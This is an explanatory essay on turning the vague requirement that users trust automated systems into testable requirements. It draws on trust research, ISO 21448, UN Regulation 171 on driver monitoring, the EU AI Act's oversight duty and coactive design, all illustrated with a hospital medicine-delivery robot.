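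The definition still depends on what people expect, though. A robot that completes 90 of every 100 rounds meets expectations on a ward that expects 85 but not on one that expects 95. A manufacturer could therefore make its robot "trustworthy" by persuading customers to expect less.

Fettweis, Grünberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing Trustworthiness and Trust in Communications*, accept that trustworthiness is relative to what a user expects, but suggest adding an absolute measure that stays the same over time. Their example is DES, an encryption method from the 1970s. The number of calculations needed to break it has hardly changed, but calculations that took years then take minutes now for the same money. Similarly, the medicine robot's absolute score would stay at 90 in 100 if rival models reached 99, while its relative score would fall as staff came to expect more.

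Engineers also have to decide which qualities to score. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) reviews more than 60 papers and standards and sorts the qualities found in them into eight categories: functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, ethics and "regulatability", which is how easily a regulator can inspect and understand the system. Engineers can measure reliability by counting failures, but may need questionnaires to judge fairness.

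Chance and colleagues propose a process in which the people affected by a system choose the qualities that matter and rate the risk attached to each. Engineers then test every quality against a minimum standard. For the riskiest qualities, they need evidence from several independent methods, such as a mathematical proof, a simulation and a physical trial. The paper illustrates the results with a fictitious robot swarm, so it doesn't show how well the process works on a real system.

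Chance and colleagues would also like to give the public a simple star rating based on how many independent kinds of evidence show that a system meets its minimum standards. A robot that barely passes three kinds of test could earn more stars than a much better robot that has passed only one. But a nurse would probably assume the stars show how well the robot works.

An average score can mislead too. Suppose one robot scores 8 out of 10 in all eight categories, while another scores 9 in seven of them and 1 for security. Both average 8, but a stranger could easily take control of the second robot. Setting a separate minimum for each category keeps high scores from making up for a low one, but meeting one minimum can make another harder to meet. Fettweis and colleagues note that better security often makes a system harder to use. For example, nurses who have to type a long password before every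 delivery may tape it to the robot, where anyone can read it.

Chance and colleagues deliberately leave users' trust out of their assessment. A robot that scores highly could therefore still go unused, or work alongside nurses who never check what it brings.

### Specifying what people do

*Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018) surveys "algorithmic assurances", features that designers program into a system to raise or lower a user's trust. Its running example is an unmanned vehicle that leads a convoy through a road network while an enemy hunts for it. A human supervisor can approve or reject the vehicle's route. One possible assurance is a display of the vehicle's estimated chance of escape.

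Israelsen and Ahmed argue that designers should use assurances to calibrate people's behaviour rather than their trust, partly because the two can diverge. In an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, feedback about a system's performance tended to increase people's reported trust, but their reliance on the system did not match it.

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar result from 1994. Information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on whether they took its advice. A designer who measured only their confidence would have called the information a success. Information did change behaviour in a 2008 study of a device that helps soldiers tell friend from foe. People who knew how reliable the device was relied on it more than people who did not.

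A requirement about reliance needs at least two numbers, one for how often people follow the system when it is right and one for how often they follow it when it is wrong. A nurse who accepts every tray would get a perfect score on the first, and one who rejects every tray would get a perfect score on the second.

Israelsen and Ahmed call an assurance "integral" if the system's main job depends on it. For example, one research team trained a vehicle to estimate its risk of a collision, and it slows down when that risk is high. A "supplemental" assurance, such as an explanation on a screen, could be removed without changing how the vehicle drives. It works only if the person notices and understands it, so designers should not expect it to influence behaviour as reliably as an integral one.

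Assurance cannot guarantee that people will behave appropriately. A manufacturer can show that nurses checked their trays during a trial, but not that they will keep doing so afterwards. A behavioural requirement also does not cover people's reasons for complying. Nurses who check trays only because a manager is watching would pass the same test as nurses who understand the robot's weaknesses.

### Misuse as a hazard

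Car engineers can instead assume that some people will rely on a system inappropriately, and design for that. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers harm that can occur even when nothing is broken, because the system has limits or because people misuse it in ways the designers could reasonably have foreseen. The hazards therefore include a driver who stops watching the road as well as a camera that can't detect objects in low sun.

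The standard distinguishes direct from indirect misuse. Direct misuse can set off dangerous behaviour, for example when a driver uses a motorway system in a town centre. Indirect misuse makes it harder to prevent harm when something else goes wrong, for example when a driver reads a message while the car steers.

Suppose nurses start handing out medicines from the robot's trays without reading the labels. The manufacturer's engineers could make the robot check the labels itself, or stop it from carrying the most dangerous drugs. They could have it hand the decision to a pharmacist whenever it detects a mismatch. They could also tackle the misuse by keeping each tray locked until someone scans the patient's wristband.

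Under this approach, manufacturers have to do more than add a line to the manual. Once they list "driver rests a hand on the wheel and looks away" as a hazard, they have to estimate how often it will happen and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. This addresses the assumption behind Autopilot's engagement check, that a hand on the wheel means the driver is paying attention. Many drivers passed that check before they crashed.

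The standard excludes "feature abuse", meaning deliberate acts that clearly violate a system's intended use. Hanging a weight on the steering wheel to fool a sensor would probably count. But if enough drivers do it, manufacturers can hardly call it unforeseeable. The analysis also covers only misuse that engineers think of, and some habits may develop only after months of uneventful use.

### A rule for eyes and hands

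UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets detailed legal requirements to address this concern about misuse. UNECE is the United Nations body where governments agree on many technical rules for vehicles in Europe and elsewhere. The regulation covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. It entered into force in September 2024 and does not apply in the United States.

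Its introduction describes the same problem as the research on overtrust: "The better the system, the more likely the driver is to trust" that it will always work, and the less the driver supervises it. Manufacturers must therefore "avoid driver overreliance". They show that they have done so by meeting the rules on driver information, monitoring and warnings, so compliance is judged by testing the car rather than by measuring the driver's state of mind.

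The car must monitor both the driver's hands and the driver's eyes. Looking at the dashboard does not count as watching the road. Above 10 km/h, the car must respond within these limits if the driver keeps looking away:

| Time looking away | What the car must do by then | Distance travelled at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road | 167 metres |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more strongly, with a sound or vibration | 267 metres |
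| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take control immediately | 433 metres |
| 18 seconds | Begin a procedure to stop safely | 600 metres |

If the driver's hands leave the wheel, the car must give a first warning within five seconds, or ten if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. It must give a stronger warning within another ten seconds. If the car starts the stopping procedure more than once on a trip, it must lock the driver out of the system until the next time the car starts.

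*New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024) compares these limits with the previous European rules, under which the system checked only the driver's hands. The first warning could come after 15 seconds, and the system could keep driving for a minute, or two kilometres at 120 km/h, before it switched itself off.

The regulation also requires manufacturers to give customers free, understandable information about what the system can and cannot do, and forbids them from misleading customers about its capabilities or level of automation. According to the introduction, manufacturers should not advertise the system with terms that national authorities have found misleading. The introduction also states that no regulation can guarantee that drivers read or understand the information.

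Every year, manufacturers must report the serious crashes they know about, the distance people drove with the system on, and how often cars started the stopping procedure. The American crash counts for Autopilot did not include this distance. However, the European figures go to the authority that approved the car, and the regulation does not require anyone to publish them.

These rules are much easier to test than "drivers shall not overtrust the car", but a driver could comply with them and still be inattentive. The regulation allows a car to count a glance at the road as renewed attention if it lasts at least 0.2 seconds. If a car applied that minimum every time, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance up for 0.2, spending 96% of the trip looking elsewhere without triggering a warning. Manufacturers must have a strategy for repeated glances away, but the regulation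 leaves the details to them.

A driver can also watch the road while thinking about something else. According to the regulation's introduction, monitoring systems cannot yet directly detect this "cognitive disengagement".

### Is five seconds too long?

Mütze works for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads. Shortly before countries voted on the draft, he argued that five seconds was too long to wait before the first warning. He pointed to a 2006 study in which glances longer than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. He wanted a limit of 3.5 seconds, or preferably two.

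The 3.5-second figure comes from the European Union's rules for distraction warnings in ordinary cars travelling above 50 km/h. Those rules only require a car to detect long looks towards the driver's lap or feet. Regulation 171 is stricter about where drivers look but more lenient about how long they look away. Mütze finds this leniency odd, because drivers are more likely to get distracted when a system is steering for them.

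Drivers sometimes have good reasons to look away for more than two seconds, and a car that warned them every time would train them to ignore the warnings. The 2006 study also doesn't show how dangerous the same glance is when a system is keeping the car in its lane. The danger may be lower while the system works and higher when it fails. Researchers could compare different limits on the road, measuring how long drivers look away and how they respond when the system makes a mistake.

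The rules have since moved towards more automation. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, reports in *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) that new amendments were adopted in June 2026. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the amendments allow a car to start a manoeuvre such as overtaking without asking the driver to confirm it. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres on motorways, but must keep them on elsewhere.

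ETSC objects that people become less attentive as systems become more capable, and that a driver who is looking at the road may not be ready to take over. The amendments also strengthen driver monitoring, but this does not answer the second objection.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises the discussion among governments in January. China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's asked a similar question. The chair of the group that drafted the amendments replied that each version added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in the previous one, which does not answer the question. Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but worried that the new features brought these systems too close to full automation.

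### Making overseers aware of their bias

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act imposes a broader duty on suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems, who must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

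These duties were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Nobody can therefore yet say how regulators will enforce them.

An inspector can easily test whether a stop button works, but an operator's awareness of automation bias is harder to test. A supplier might try to demonstrate it with a paragraph in the manual or a slide in a training course. Even real awareness may not be enough, because a 2010 review of automation research by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent the bias.

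Legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argued in 2025 that the Act pays too little attention to how a system's design and the setting where people use it cause automation bias. A nurse with 40 trays to check in 20 minutes may know about the bias and still not have time to read the labels. A limit on trays per hour would be easier to verify than her awareness of the bias, and might do more good.

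The duty is still useful because it requires suppliers to tell users about a predictable human weakness. A hospital could strengthen it by asking for evidence that overseers catch mistakes.

### Designing for interdependence

The substitutes so far mostly treat the person as a check on the machine. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, start from the ways in which people and robots depend on each other during a shared task. They ask designers to provide three things:

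- observability, so that each partner can see the other's relevant status and what it knows about the task
- predictability, so that each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them
- directability, so that each can influence what the other does

To turn these into requirements, designers break a job into small steps. For each step, they record whether the robot can do it alone, can do it but not reliably, needs help or can't do it at all. They then record whether a person could make the step faster or more reliable, or whether the step requires a person.

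Suppose the medicine robot can ride in a lift but sometimes fails to get out because people are blocking the door. A nurse could help by asking them to move, but only if she knows the robot is stuck. She needs an alert that names the lift, a rough idea of how long the robot will wait before it gives up, and a way to send it to another floor. The robot's software needs information about whether anyone is coming. These are all ordinary requirements that engineers can test.

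A robot can be predictable without always behaving in the same way, and requiring it to do so would defeat one purpose of autonomy. For example, a nurse doesn't need to know which corridor the robot will use if it gives her an accurate arrival time and notifies her when that time changes.

Johnson's team used this approach when it won the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which people operated simulated disaster robots. That is encouraging, but we can't tell from a contest how much of the success came from the design method rather than the team's skill. Expert operators who have helped to build a robot also know much more about it than a nurse on a busy ward would. Even with this method, engineers don't know whether people will look at the information or help the robot when they have other work to do.

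### Rewriting the requirement

The hospital could replace "users shall trust the delivery robot" with five requirements. The thresholds are invented, and a real hospital would base them on its patients, drugs and building. A robot that meets all five requirements on paper could still fail in use.

1. *On each type of route, the robot shall take the right batch to the right room within 15 minutes on at least 490 of 500 trial trips.* This tests the robot's reliability separately for short trips and long rounds. A robot that really succeeds only 97% of the time would still have about one chance in nine of passing through luck. A robot that deserves to pass could also have all ten of its failures during visiting hours, when the corridors are full, so the ward that receives insulin at that time would get much worse service than the total suggests.

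2. *The robot shall report every failed or late delivery to the worker who sent it within 30 seconds, and shall display "delivered" only after someone at the destination has scanned the batch.* This makes it harder to win trust by hiding failures. But the report might appear on a screen at the nurses' station while the worker is in the storeroom. Someone at the destination might also scan a whole row of batches to clear the screen, without checking that they are in the right room.

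3. *In unannounced checks during ordinary shifts, nurses shall stop at least 27 of 30 wrongly filled trays, and they shall steer by hand no more than 10% of trips on routes where the robot has passed its delivery test.* A supervisor would plant the wrong trays and make sure that none reached a patient. The first number limits misuse and the second limits disuse, which was the hospital's original worry. However, 27 out of 30 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 73% to 98%. If the supervisor plants errors often, nurses may also stay more alert than they would with real errors, which might turn up once a year. As for steering, a manager could meet the limit by forbidding nurses to do it, even when they have good reason to.

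4. *The robot shall keep each tray locked until someone scans the patient's wristband, and shall refuse any route that is not on its approved list.* This treats a skipped check as a foreseeable hazard. The lock could work perfectly while staff find a way round it. When Ross Koppel and colleagues studied hospitals that used barcodes to check medicines in 2008, they found that staff had attached copies of patients' barcodes to carts, doorframes and their own belts. A nurse with such a copy could open the tray in the corridor, and the robot's records would show a correct check at the bedside.

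5. *After a week of working with the robot, nurses shall correctly predict its next action in at least 45 of 50 recorded situations, and shall be able to stop it within three seconds.* This tests whether people can anticipate and direct the robot. If the robot simply carries on down the corridor in 45 of the recordings, a nurse who always answers "it will carry on" will pass without understanding anything. The test therefore needs plenty of blocked lifts, closed doors and lost connections. Even a nurse who predicts correctly that the robot is about to get stuck may be unable to leave a patient to help it.

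The contract should also specify when the hospital will repeat the tests. A software update could change the robot's reliability or make its actions harder to predict, so the hospital should repeat the first and last tests after every update. It should repeat the unannounced checks on a separate timetable, perhaps every six months, because nurses' habits change too.
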